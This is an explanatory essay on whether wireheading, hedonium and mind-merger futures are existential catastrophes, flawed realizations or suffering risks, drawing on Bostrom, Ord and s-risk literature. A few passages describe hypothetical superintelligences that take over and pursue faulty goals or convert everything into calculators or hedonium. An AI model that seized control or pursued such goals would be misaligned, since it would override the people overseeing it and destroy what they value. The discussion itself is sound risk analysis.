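# Are wireheading and mind-merger futures existential catastrophes, flawed realizations or suffering risks?

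## What are wireheading and merger futures, and why is it hard to say what is wrong with them?

Wireheading is the production of pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward system, without the food, company or success that normally activates it. A mind merger is the fusion of two or more minds into one. Both remain speculative on any large scale. Writers on the long-term future discuss them because either could let a civilization last for ages in great comfort while losing most of what people now care about. Such a future might have no projects or friendships, and in the extreme case only one person. Researchers who study catastrophic futures have several names for outcomes that humanity should do almost anything to avoid, but it is unclear which of them, if any, fits a future in which everyone is happy.

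### From electrodes to redesigned minds

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments on rats. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and gave them a pedal that switched on the current. According to *Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay by the philosopher David Pearce on HedWeb, a rat with the electrode in the right place may press the pedal up to 10,000 times an hour, continue for a whole day and night, and cross an electrified grid to get back to it.

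The evidence that the rat then starves to death is weaker than the popular version of the story suggests. In *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) found that Olds and Milner never measured starvation, since they killed the animals for examination. In the one study they cite where rats did starve themselves, the experimenters recorded only weight loss and kept the rats alive. By contrast, most monkeys with nearly unlimited access to cocaine or amphetamines died within five days.

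A few humans have had the same opportunity. Around 1970 the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in the brain of a 24-year-old man, "patient B-19", hoping to cure him of depression and of his attraction to men. The BBC's *The science of addiction* calls the experiment "shabby and shameful". Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that the man pressed the button to stimulate himself about 1,500 times in one three-hour session. By Heath's account, he felt pleasure and warmth, and he protested when the session ended. Turchin and Denkenberger quote a 1986 case of a woman who had electrodes implanted to treat chronic pain, one of which aroused her sexually. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She sometimes begged her relatives to limit her access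 to the device, but soon demanded it back.

Such subjects may not enjoy themselves as much as their behaviour suggests. Wanting and liking depend on connected but distinguishable brain circuits, and HedWeb notes that some investigators link the dopamine system mainly to wanting. An electrode could therefore compel someone to keep pressing a button while giving them little pleasure. *Wireheading*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, says that most forms of wireheading imagined so far may work this way, but that there is no apparent reason why another form could not produce real pleasure. A world of people compelled to press a button they do not enjoy would plainly be a disaster, so the hard cases are those in which the pleasure is genuine.

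The same entry also defines wireheading more broadly, as any method that maximizes good feeling directly and thereby yields "counterfeit utility", failing to realize what people value. This describes people's worry fairly, but it can't help us decide whether a wireheading future is a failure, because failure is part of the definition. It is better to define a wireheading future neutrally, as a lasting future in which direct stimulation or design keeps minds in pleasure, whatever else is true of their lives.

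The last clause admits some attractive worlds. The essay *Wireheading Done Right* defines wireheads as beings who have changed their reward architecture so as to be happy all the time, and then tries to design good ones. Its imagined couple wake up full of drive, turn creative and contemplative in the afternoon, and relax deeply at night. Having enough of one kind of euphoria makes the next easier to reach, so they never get stuck. They work, see friends and go on learning. Pearce hopes for something similar but doesn't call it "wireheading". He wants genetic engineering to replace suffering with "gradients" of well-being, so that a bad day is merely less wonderful than a good one. A 2026 page on HedWeb explains that the gradients matter because a creature uses feelings to judge how it is doing. Perfectly uniform well-being would remove that signal and leave something else to guide the creature,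 perhaps machines that feel nothing. Most of what people find disturbing about wireheading comes from the uniform kind.

### Hedonium and merged minds

A more extreme future replaces people with hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. The term comes from a 2012 essay by the researcher Carl Shulman, according to EA Forum's *Hedonium*. In *Science AMA series*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagines an AI that has pleasure as its only final goal and tries to get the most out of its hardware. It would leave out every mental faculty that pleasure does not strictly need, which might include memory, sensory perception and language. It might simulate minds coarsely, replace repeated computations with a lookup table, or let many minds share most of their underlying machinery. The result would hardly be a particular individual. Nobody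 knows how to make hedonium, and the essay *Illusionists should try to build hedonium* points out that nobody has even drawn up a blueprint.

Mergers start from existing people and preserve more of them. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) describe a "coalesced mind", which forms when artificial connections join two or more brains until each can consciously access whatever the others know. They reason from split-brain cases. The two hemispheres of a human brain communicate through some 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, and when surgeons cut these, two centres of awareness appear with separate knowledge and preferences. They argue that joining two brains with connections on a comparable scale should therefore produce one conscious process. In 2012 the technology could manage hundreds of connections, but a merger would probably need millions.

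A merger future is a lasting future in which formerly separate minds have fused into one mind or a few. Minds can coalesce to different degrees. At the light end, two people occasionally swap information, or a student might borrow a teacher's skill. At the far end, their thought processes become one. Only this full fusion raises the question of whether anyone is left. Sotala and Valpola give ordinary reasons for wanting to merge. An economist joined to a physicist could notice links that neither would see alone, and partners who have merged can no longer betray each other.

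### Decline on the way, and the state at the end

Wireheading could do harm long before anyone was permanently wireheaded. Turchin and Denkenberger think reward stimulation is very unlikely to cause human extinction directly. But they think it might contribute to the collapse of a civilization through overdoses, self-neglect and fewer births, and that such a collapse could later lead to extinction.

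A technique would need an unusual combination of properties for that. It would have to spread as knowledge, like a recipe, so that police could not cut off the supply. It would also have to be easy to use, tempt people towards ever higher doses, and give users a motive to recruit others. And it would have to look harmless for long enough to become common, because societies learn to cope with vices that kill slowly and to shun those that kill at once. One of the more lurid examples proposed is an escaped gut bacterium that makes its carriers euphoric, and so glad to pass it on.

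They also give some reasons for reassurance. Most people never try hard drugs, although they could get them. Tastes in pleasure vary, and it is hard to imagine everyone doing the same thing at once. Over the long run, natural selection would favour whoever abstained. These points count against wireheading as a cause of extinction, but much less against a wireheading future that people set up deliberately, with machines to feed them and no need for children. If such a future were stable, it would avoid the decline, but there would still be the question of whether what it contained was good.

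### Four test cases

The cases below take the decline out of the picture. All four are irreversible, and none contains any suffering once it is in place.

| Case | What happens | Consent | Subjects afterwards | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen bliss | Everyone opts for permanent, uniform pleasure | Everyone's | As many as before | Projects, relationships, learning |
| Hedonium replacement | Humanity gives way to pleasure-producing matter | Not assumed | Unclear | All of that, and persons too |
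| Willing merger | All minds fuse into one contented mind | Everyone's | One | Other people, and whatever depends on there being any |
| Forced merger | Someone imposes the same fusion on all minds | None | One | The same as in willing merger |

The two mergers produce the same mind, so anyone who judges them differently must be objecting to how the fusion came about rather than to the mind that exists for the next billion years. Persons survive in chosen bliss but not in hedonium replacement, so comparing those two helps to separate the value of pleasure from the value of someone having it.

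Consent is harder to judge in practice than in the table. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness* describes a 33-year-old German patient who wanted to decide for himself how happy his brain stimulation should make him, and a 2012 article on whether that choice was his or his doctors'. Such a patient judges the setting with the same faculty that the setting alters. With mergers, the problem is economic pressure. Sotala and Valpola observe that if minds that agree to merge do better in the labour market, everyone else comes under pressure to join, and minds indifferent to their own identity may end up dominating. Everyone could then agree to a merger without choosing it very freely. They also ask, without answering, whether a merger without consent is equivalent to murder.

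The irreversibility of these futures is also an assumption. Cutting the connections between merged minds might restore two separate minds, or it might do serious damage after a certain stage. Sotala and Valpola list this among the unknowns. If people could leave a state of bliss whenever they liked, it would be more like a very long holiday, and much less alarming.

For similar reasons, we have to stipulate that there is no suffering. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that switching off the current could leave an addict in torment, that another part of a wireheaded brain might still feel hunger, and that anyone who can stimulate the pleasure centres can also reach the nearby pain centres. The number of subjects matters because many theories add up well-being across individuals. This is difficult for hedonium, since minds that share most of their machinery are hard to count. The missing goods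 also differ from case to case. A merged mind might still prove theorems or write music, which beings in uniform bliss could not do.

### Labels, theories and the zero point

Three labels might apply to these futures. An existential catastrophe is an event that ends Earth-originating intelligent life early or permanently destroys most of its potential for good. Bostrom uses "flawed realization" for an existential catastrophe in which a civilization reaches technological maturity but can only ever realize a small part of the value that was possible. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far.

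Calling a future a flawed realization means objecting that good things never arrive in it, while calling it a suffering risk means objecting that it contains terrible things. The entry on suffering risks at LessWrong, a community site on rationality and AI, makes this contrast when it says that some existential risks are frightening because they cause bad experiences, not just because they prevent good ones. A number line with arbitrary figures makes the difference easier to see.

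```
 -100                    0     +5                  +100
   |---------------------|-----|---------------------|
 universe            no sentient  a little       best future
 full of agony       life         good           within reach
```

The zero point is the value of a future with no sentient life. Loss of value is the absence of good that could have existed, measured as distance from the right-hand end. A future at +5 has lost 95 points but is still better than one with no sentient life. Disvalue is the presence of something bad in itself, such as agony, and enough of it puts a future below zero. Shulman also coined "dolorium" for the left-hand extreme, described on the EA Forum as resources optimized for producing pain.

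Two futures can sit at the same point on the line and contain very different amounts of suffering. A future with 100 points of good and 95 of suffering comes out at +5, and so does a quiet world with 5 points of good and no suffering. Both have lost the same amount, but only the first contains vast suffering. How much a future has lost and how much suffering it contains are therefore separate questions, though people who dislike a future tend to answer both at once.

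Where the test cases belong on the line depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers sort the answers into three families. According to hedonism, a life is good for the person living it to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. According to preference theories, it is good to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or desire them. Psychology has a related contrast between pleasure and a sense of meaning or engagement in life, and Berridge and Kringelbach write in *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being* that well-being has long seemed to require at least these two ingredients. Chosen bliss supplies unlimited pleasure but no engagement, unless a steady feeling of meaningfulness that isn't about anything counts.

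### The missing complainant

In a civilization of wireheads, people would lie in bliss all day while robots fed and maintained them. According to the Alignment Forum, this would be a state of maximum happiness with no art, love or scientific discovery. Most people find this horrible but have trouble saying why. When an outcome is bad, somebody is usually in pain, has been wronged, or lacks something they want. In chosen bliss, nobody is in pain, everybody agreed to it, and nobody wants anything else. Forcing minds to merge is a grave wrong, but the wrong happens at the beginning, and the resulting mind has no complaint about the ages that follow. In both cases, the objection comes from people now, and the inhabitants of these futures would not understand it.

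Pearce thinks outsiders are poor judges of wireheading. They expect it to be monotonous, but boredom has a neurochemical basis, and Pearce says that stimulating the pleasure centres never becomes dull. He attributes outsiders' revulsion to the way evolution attached feelings to ideas. This answers the worry that wireheads would get bored, but it is a weaker reply to the objection that they would have nobody to love, because that objection is not about how they would feel. People can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same imagined future. According to LessWrong's entry on hedonium, some people regard a universe full of it as a good thing, while others take its awfulness as proof that happiness is not all that matters.

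Fiction writers noticed this difficulty early. In *The Final Circle of Paradise*, by the Strugatsky brothers, anyone can turn an ordinary radio into a device that gives dreams so good that users die of exhaustion rather than come back. A convert tells the hero, Zhilin, that he has never lived as vividly as he did that day in the bathtub. Zhilin doesn't deny it, but asks whether the forty years before were in vain, along with the fight against the fascists. Eliezer Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide" combines bliss with a kind of merger. Aliens who have engineered pain out of themselves offer to do the same for humanity and to blend the values of the species. The aliens mean well, and the humans must decide whether they have any grounds for refusing.

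## Where do the existential-risk classifications put these futures?

The usual classifications of existential risk are based on comparing what a civilization ends up with to what it could have had, so a blissful or merged future isn't ruled out as an existential catastrophe just because nobody inside it would complain. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) gave an early version of the definition, in which any loss of potential had to be permanent and drastic.

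He reached this definition by classifying risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. Existential risks affect all of humanity and are "terminal", meaning that the victims either die or suffer irreversible damage that radically reduces their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. For a single person, his examples of terminal outcomes are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison. Brain injury is a useful comparison for chosen bliss. A severely injured patient may be content, but the family still thinks something terrible has happened because they remember what the patient had hoped to do. People who choose bliss, however, get the life they aspire to when they make the choice. Whether that choice counts as terminal depends on whether we go by those aspirations or by the ones they had before they were tempted.

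### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four categories. In a bang, intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, his word for a society of beings with much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives than ours. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises, but it is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, or keeps only a minuscule part of what it could have had.

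Bliss and merger futures fit Bostrom's category of shrieks best. In each, an advanced civilization keeps one good thing, such as pleasure or a single contented mind, and gives up nearly everything else it could have done. None of the shrieks Bostrom lists is a world of pleasure, but one has the same structure: a stable world government with mistaken religious or ethical convictions decides to realize only a very small part of the good things a posthuman world could contain. If the conviction were that only pleasure matters, the result would be a wireheading future or hedonium. In another shriek, which resembles the forced merger, a mind copied from a brain into a computer improves itself until it is powerful enough to shape the whole world around its own preferences. A merged mind would have the same control over the world, although it would at least be made from everyone's minds.

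Bostrom admits that we can't tell which scenarios are shrieks until we know what is desirable, though he thinks some would qualify on most reasonable interpretations. He points out that many people want very much to live to see the posthuman world themselves. If that wish is a large part of what makes such a world desirable, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a shriek, because almost everyone now alive would have died by then. He leaves this problem unsolved. Conversely, anyone who thinks that pleasure is the only desirable thing can say that a universe full of pleasure isn't a narrow band at all, and so isn't a shriek.

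Bostrom classifies Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a crunch rather than a shriek. The novel, in which a world state keeps its citizens happy with conditioning and a drug called soma, is the best-known precursor of the wireheading future. Bostrom cites it as an example of a misguided world government that makes itself safe against revolt and permanently stops humanity from developing to a posthuman level. It counts as a crunch because the government blocks this development, regardless of the citizens' drugged happiness.

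This makes chosen bliss harder to classify. In the test case, everyone opts for permanent, uniform pleasure at an unspecified level of development. People who no longer learn or make anything don't obviously have greater intellectual capacities than we do. If humanity made this choice during this century, the result would be a crunch, because human life would continue but could no longer develop into posthumanity. Chosen bliss is a shriek only if people are already posthuman when they choose it, or if the redesign that keeps them happy itself counts as an enhancement.

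The route matters too, since reaching the same state gradually would count as a whimper. The main whimper that Bostrom describes is evolutionary. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection among them would be far quicker than among animals, and it might favour activities that we don't value. He calls those who spend some of their resources on things like play that bring no competitive advantage "hobbyists". If property rights were close to perfect, the hobbyists would survive, but their share of the world's resources would shrink. Otherwise they might die out, and whatever replaced them might not be conscious. He thinks the only protection may be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organization, which could be a democratic world government.

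Mergers could come about in this way. Sotala and Valpola worried that minds willing to merge would do better in the labour market. In such a market, separate persons would be the hobbyists, since keeping their individuality would make them less productive. Wireheading is different because beings in uniform bliss devote all their resources to something that produces nothing, so competitors would quickly overrun them. A blissful world could last only if something protected it from competition, and the obvious candidate is a singleton. A singleton would prevent an evolutionary whimper, but it could also keep a civilization in bliss forever. Under its protection, people might drift into bliss gradually over several centuries, which would also be a whimper.

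Replacing everyone with hedonium would kill them in any case, but it could be classed as either a bang or a shriek. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence under both. In his example of a bang, we ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, the machine takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given. A machine that turned everything into hedonium would do both. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a superintelligence that held humanity back indefinitely would be a shriek, because it would itself count as a form of posthumanity unless it were very limited. By that reasoning, hedonium with an intelligent caretaker is a shriek. If the caretaker then converts itself into hedonium, the category changes to a bang, because no intelligence remains.

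### Reaching maturity and wasting it

Eleven years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* replaced these categories with four classes based on technological maturity, the stage at which a civilization's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible. Human extinction means that humanity, here meaning Earth-originating intelligent life, ends before it reaches maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In a flawed realization, it reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects, but later developments permanently destroy them.

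Most of the old scenarios fit into the new scheme. Crunches correspond roughly to permanent stagnation and shrieks to flawed realization. Bostrom splits up the whimpers, putting undesirable evolutionary competition under "ephemeral realization" and hostile aliens under subsequent ruination. Ephemeral realization is a kind of flawed realization in which a mature civilization starts well but is bound to degenerate because of how it was set up.

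He defines both terms without mentioning suffering. A flaw is dismal if it allows only a small part of the value that could otherwise have been realized, and irremediable if nobody can feasibly correct it afterwards.

The relevant value is the total over the whole remaining life of the universe. A civilization that starts from one planet would need billions of years to control even 1% of the resources it could eventually reach, so what it does just after reaching maturity makes little difference to the total. Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief" by this measure. Bliss could therefore count as a flawed realization only if it were permanent, and a civilization that spent a million years in bliss before resuming other pursuits would not qualify.

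Besides the ephemeral kind, flawed realizations include the "unconsummated realization", which matters most here. In this kind, humanity develops mature technology but fails to put it to good use. Bostrom's first example is a rich civilization of machines without consciousness, where arguably nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. In his second, some consciousness survives, but much less than a better use of resources would have produced. In his third, there is a vast amount of experience, but it is of poor quality, and minds are much less happy than they could have been. In his last, there are vast numbers of very happy minds, but with "some other crucial ingredient of a maximally valuable future missing".

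Of everything in these classifications, that last example comes closest to addressing blissful futures directly. It shows that a future full of happy minds can still be an existential catastrophe, but only if something besides happiness has value and losing it removes most of the value that was available. Suppose that friendship, knowledge and art made up 30% of the value of the best possible future, and that they added to its value independently of happiness. A future with maximal happiness and nothing else would keep the other 70%, so the loss would be serious but the result hardly dismal. Suppose instead that happiness is worth little without some of these other things. Then the same future would be dismal however happy everyone was. The word "crucial" suggests that Bostrom had something like the second case in mind, but he doesn't say what the missing ingredient is.

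One candidate comes from the philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length in the same paper. Adams thinks our concern for the future should rest on a commitment to a network of shared projects, including the search for a juster society, scientific and philosophical inquiry, the arts, and the lives of children and grandchildren. He compares human history to a person's life, whose shape has an interest beyond that of any single experience in it, and says the course of history likewise matters in ways that the total or average quality of life at a given time doesn't capture. Bostrom cites this view as further support for preventing existential catastrophes of every kind, but it bears especially on chosen bliss, which would end all of these projects without making any moment less pleasant.

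The mergers could be unconsummated realizations for either of two reasons. If fusing billions of minds leaves much less experience than there would have been, the mergers resemble the example in which consciousness has become scarce. If the merged mind has as much experience as the separate minds would have had, the objection must be that the future lacks a crucial ingredient, other people.

Chosen bliss also has a flaw that doesn't depend on what pleasure is worth, at least if everyone stays on Earth. By definition, it has no more subjects than before. A billion blissful people living for a billion years would add up to 10^18 years of life. Bostrom gives 10^34 as a lower bound on the years of biological human life that the reachable universe could support, so Earth-bound bliss would realize at most one part in 10^16 of the possible total. A hedonist should find that dismal too, since almost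 all the possible pleasure would never exist. Hedonium spread over the galaxies would not have this problem. People who disagree completely about the worth of pleasure could therefore agree, for different reasons, that chosen bliss is a flawed realization, but still disagree about hedonium.

### When the bliss begins

The class also depends on timing. If everyone enters bliss before technological maturity, the result is permanent stagnation, specifically what Bostrom calls "plateauing", where progress levels off far below maturity. If a mature civilization flourishes for a while with excellent prospects and then votes for permanent bliss, the result is subsequent ruination. But if it first realizes a reasonably large part of its potential, its later retirement into bliss may not be a catastrophe. Bostrom similarly regards a civilization that flourishes until the heat death of the universe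 as an existential success.

He thinks subsequent ruination might be improbable, partly because a mature civilization would have superintelligent advice and could see dangers coming. This is less reassuring about blissful futures than about asteroids, because foresight helps with outcomes that people already want to avoid. A superintelligent adviser could predict every detail of a blissful future and still not warn anyone against it if neither the adviser nor anyone else regarded it as a loss.

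Timing also affects whether the classification depends on one's values. Bostrom points out that he defines extinction and stagnation in purely descriptive terms, while the other two classes require a value judgement. Bliss before maturity is therefore permanent stagnation whatever one thinks of pleasure. After maturity, bliss is an existential catastrophe only if it forfeits most of the attainable value, so a hedonist and someone who agrees with Adams can classify the same future differently.

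In the early case, a hedonist might have to call a future an existential catastrophe and also think it rather good. Bostrom accepts this sort of oddity, saying that it is not a conceptual truth that existential catastrophes are bad, and that some premature extinctions might be relatively benign according to some theories. In most discussions, people use the term as a condemnation, so even a classification that fits the definition can easily imply a harsher judgment than the definition supports.

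### Dystopias that people want

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) pays more attention to what people want. In *The precipice*, he defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and sorts the possibilities by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives but in a terrible form with little or no value. He divides unrecoverable dystopias into three types, which EA Forum's *Dystopia* explains differ in whether none, some or most of the people living in them want the dystopia.

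People can trap each other in a dystopia that none of them wants. The entry borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. In his imaginary society, everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but none can safely be the first to stop. Enforced dystopias are more familiar. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard fictional example, and the entry suggests North Korea as a local one.

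A future in which people choose bliss would be a desired dystopia. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a 2020 post by the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes several of Ord's examples of such dystopias. They include worlds where people never recognise a key form of harm or injustice, worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion, and worlds where people deliberately replace themselves with something they don't realise is much less valuable, such as machines that can't feel anything.

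The last example is close to hedonium replacement and to chosen bliss, but people who hand the world over to unfeeling machines have made a factual mistake, because they thought the machines would be conscious. People who choose bliss may know exactly what it will be like. To call the result a dystopia, one has to say that a whole civilization is wrong about what is worth having, which is a much bolder claim than saying it got a fact wrong.

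The willing merger is also a desired dystopia, if it is a dystopia at all. The classification of the forced merger depends on whether we go by people's wishes before or after it. Everyone who went into it objected, so it looks enforced, but the only inhabitant afterwards is contented, so it also looks desired. It seems better to go by the wishes people had when they entered, because otherwise a tyrant could turn an enforced dystopia into a desired one by rewiring the victims. Readers of Orwell's novel don't usually think things have improved when its hero comes to love Big Brother at the end. By the same standard, if nobody forces a merger but each person would rather stay separate and merges only to keep a job, it begins as an undesired dystopia, even though the resulting mind is perfectly happy.

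The EA Forum uses "dystopia" for any civilization devoid of most value, so the term can apply even where everyone is happy. It notes that the verdict depends on the moral theory. For a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, a world where everyone lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries might be a dystopia if it were permanent, because worlds optimized for good experience would be so much better. By that standard, hedonium would not be a dystopia, but a comfortable, varied, recognisably human future might be.

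### Catastrophes that nobody notices

The word "catastrophe" can also mislead, because it suggests a pandemic or a nuclear war, with a clear start and visible destruction. Convergence Analysis argues that an existential catastrophe needn't be a distinct event or look catastrophic to anyone at the time. Ord compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child may not suffer yet, but the decision may already have ensured that its life will go badly. By the same reasoning, if humanity could do far better than it does today, anything that permanently locked in the present state of civilization would be an existential catastrophe.

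An uneducated child can at least grow up and resent what the parents did, which the inhabitants of chosen bliss never will.

In writing about climate change, Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the effects come much later. In a future of chosen bliss, that point might be the day when the last person able to reverse the procedure agreed to have it, even though everyone would only feel better.

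Convergence Analysis distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. A future of bliss that its inhabitants could leave at any time but never did would belong to the second group, even though it might last just as long and contain exactly the same experiences as one they could not leave. Bostrom's test of whether anyone could feasibly put things right gives a less definite answer, because it is unclear whether a remedy is feasible if nobody will ever want it. The four test cases avoid this problem because they are all stipulated to be irreversible.

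### The four cases side by side

The table assumes that the civilization is technologically mature when the change happens, except where noted. It also assumes that most of the attainable value is lost, which a hedonist could dispute.

| Case | 2002 categories | 2013 classes | Ord's types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen bliss | Shriek; crunch if it comes early; whimper if people drift into it | Unconsummated realization; plateauing if it comes early | Desired dystopia |
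| Hedonium replacement | Shriek if some intelligence remains; bang if none does | Unconsummated realization; extinction if intelligent life ends before maturity | Desired dystopia if people chose it; otherwise closer to extinction |
| Willing merger | Shriek; whimper if gradual | Unconsummated realization | Desired dystopia |
| Forced merger | Shriek | Unconsummated realization | Enforced dystopia, judged by wishes on entry |

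The merger rows also depend on the assumption that a single mind counts as a continuation of humanity, which is a question about personal identity that none of these schemes resolves.

Flawed realization is one of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe, so if chosen bliss is a flawed realization, it is also an existential catastrophe. Although "flawed" sounds mild, Bostrom regards this class and the other two non-extinction classes as comparable in seriousness to extinction.

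The labels probably seem to compete because people use two terms loosely. They often say "existential" when they mean extinction, but EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* notes that humanity could fail to realize its potential even if the species survived indefinitely. People also use "existential risk" for both the disaster and the chance of it. Convergence Analysis thinks that Bostrom does this when he describes his four classes as types of risk. The irreversible blissful world is the catastrophe, and the risk is the probability of ending up in it.

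None of these labels shows which side of the zero point a future is on. Bostrom's uncontroversial example of a dismal flawed realization is a few people living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological capabilities unused. The same class can also include futures with vast numbers of very happy minds. In 2002 he also classed the world of his self-improving upload as a shriek, though he allowed that it might be "worse than worthless". His later paper charts risks by scope and severity, with existential risks rated "crushing", meaning that they kill people or permanently and drastically reduce their quality of life. He notes that the chart could be extended to "hellish" severity, for states much worse than not existing, but says he won't explore the idea.

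A list of outcomes that Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger published in 2022 does mark a zero point, the value of an empty universe. The highest grade, "Strong Utopia", requires at least 95% of the future's potential value. A "Pretty Good" future is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person today. "Conscious Meh" futures have plenty of conscious experience and fall short of that standard, but are no worse than an empty universe. "Unconscious Meh" futures have similar value but little or no experience. The two dystopian grades are worse than an empty universe.

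Hedonium could fit several grades on this list. Someone who values pleasure highly might rate it "Pretty Good" or above, while someone who thinks pleasure alone is worth very little would rate it "Conscious Meh". If the hedonium felt nothing, it would belong in the unconscious grade. It would belong in either of the dystopian grades only if something in it were bad in itself, and it is not obvious what that could be in a future without pain.

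## Does a future without pain meet the definition of a suffering risk?

None of the usual definitions of a suffering risk covers a future in which nobody suffers, however much that future has lost. The four test cases are stipulated to contain no suffering, so they are not suffering risks. But a blissful civilization would still need power, repairs and protection from rivals, and whatever provided these might not be blissful. The populations could also be so large that even a tiny proportion of minds in agony would together suffer more than humanity ever has.

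### What the definitions require

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) examined the "hellish" severity that Bostrom had left unexplored. They argue that if a person can meet a fate worse than death, a civilization can meet a fate worse than extinction. Their definition of a suffering risk, which is the standard one, requires severe suffering on an astronomical scale, "vastly exceeding" all suffering on Earth so far.

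A painless future does not meet the definition of a suffering risk, however large it is. Sotala and Gloor treat even a future run on values that everyone today would find worthless as having zero value rather than negative value.

Some of the evidence that Sotala and Gloor give for fates worse than death has little to do with pain. In a survey they cite, most hospital patients with severe illnesses said that incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube, and being unable to get out of bed would each be worse than dying. None of these conditions has to be painful, and a wirehead whose body is maintained by robots might have all three. Sotala and Gloor caution that the patients were mostly judging conditions they had not experienced. Still, people's idea of a fate worse than death seems to be broader than the definition of a suffering risk, which covers only severe suffering.

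Daniel's talk *S-risks* (2017) gives almost the same definition, with "cosmic" in place of "astronomical". He says that s-risks would remove everything valuable and also bring a lot of disvalue. A critic could argue that painless wireheading would remove everything valuable, but could hardly argue that it would bring a lot of disvalue.

The write-up now opens with a newer definition, in which s-risks are risks of events that "bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" means relative to expected future suffering, not past suffering. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) starts with this definition but returns to the older one when comparing s-risks with existential risks. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* attributes the newer wording to Althaus and Gloor (2016) and specifies that the suffering must be intense and involuntary.

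Baumann's 2022 book, *Avoiding the Worst*, defines s-risks differently. According to Rozas, in *Review of the book*, it uses the total amount of suffering, which must be astronomical and unprecedented. Rozas objects that this is too broad. Suppose that people settle the whole universe and all have amazing lives, except that each of them feels something very mildly unpleasant for a few minutes. With enough people, the total suffering would be astronomical, and one of the best futures anyone could hope for would count as a serious s-risk. The older definition avoids this by requiring the suffering to be "severe". Without that requirement, a wireheading future could count as an s-risk just because enough minds each felt brief, mild discomfort.

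Rozas prefers to define s-risks as possible futures with substantial suffering, but mentions an alternative that covers any future that is highly disvaluable in expectation. This alternative doesn't mention suffering, so it could include a painless future if something other than suffering is bad in itself. All the other wordings exclude painless futures. Rozas also says that dystopias differ from s-risks because a dystopia need not contain astronomical suffering, and cites *Brave New World* there.

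### Three kinds of suffering outcome

Sotala and Gloor divide bad outcomes into three types. In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of the population is in hellish suffering at some point in time, and the population is so large that this fraction suffers far more than everyone in Earth's history combined. In a net suffering outcome, more people at some point in time have lives filled mostly with suffering than lives filled mostly with happiness. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber those filled mostly with happiness among all the people who will ever live.

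They explain net suffering with a simple calculation that scores a mostly happy life +1, a mostly unhappy life −1, and never existing 0. This counts lives without measuring how good or bad each one is. So a world with two mildly miserable people for every ecstatic one has net suffering, while a world with two mildly happy people for every person under torture does not.

None of the four test cases fits any of these types. In chosen bliss, every life scores +1. Hedonium scores +1 for each subject it contains, or nothing if it contains none. A merged mind is a single happy life.

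A mind-merger could count as pan-generational net suffering solely because of the lives lived before it. If the sum includes those lives, and most of them were miserable, the merged mind's one happy life would hardly change the total. Hedonium could add enough happy subjects to reverse the balance, if its subjects can be counted.

### One sufferer in a trillion

Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. A future of nearly complete bliss could have that many minds around one star, with one in every trillion in agony and the rest in bliss.

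```
minds around the star              10^25
share in agony                     1 in 10^12
minds in agony                     10^13  (ten trillion)
humans ever born, roughly          1.17 × 10^11
sufferers per human ever born      about 85
```

By a common estimate, about 117 billion humans have been born, so there would be about 85 minds in agony for every human who has ever lived. But they would be such a small share of the population that someone who interviewed a billion inhabitants at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of meeting any of them.

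This could be an astronomical suffering outcome. It is far from a net suffering outcome, because there are almost a trillion blissful minds for each one in agony. Weighing lives by intensity wouldn't necessarily change that. Even if the agony were a million times as bad as the bliss was good, the bliss would outweigh it by almost a million to one.

However, the older definition refers to all suffering on Earth, including that of animals. DiGiovanni writes that farms killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 onwards, rising to about 70 billion by 2020. If the number rose steadily, farms killed about 2 trillion over those fifty years. Ten trillion is five times as many, which may not be "vastly" more.

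Counting wild animals raises the threshold much further. Animals have existed for over 500 million years, so an average of 20,000 painful deaths a year would add up to ten trillion, and the real number must be far higher. The star would therefore fall short of the threshold if we counted only the number of sufferers.

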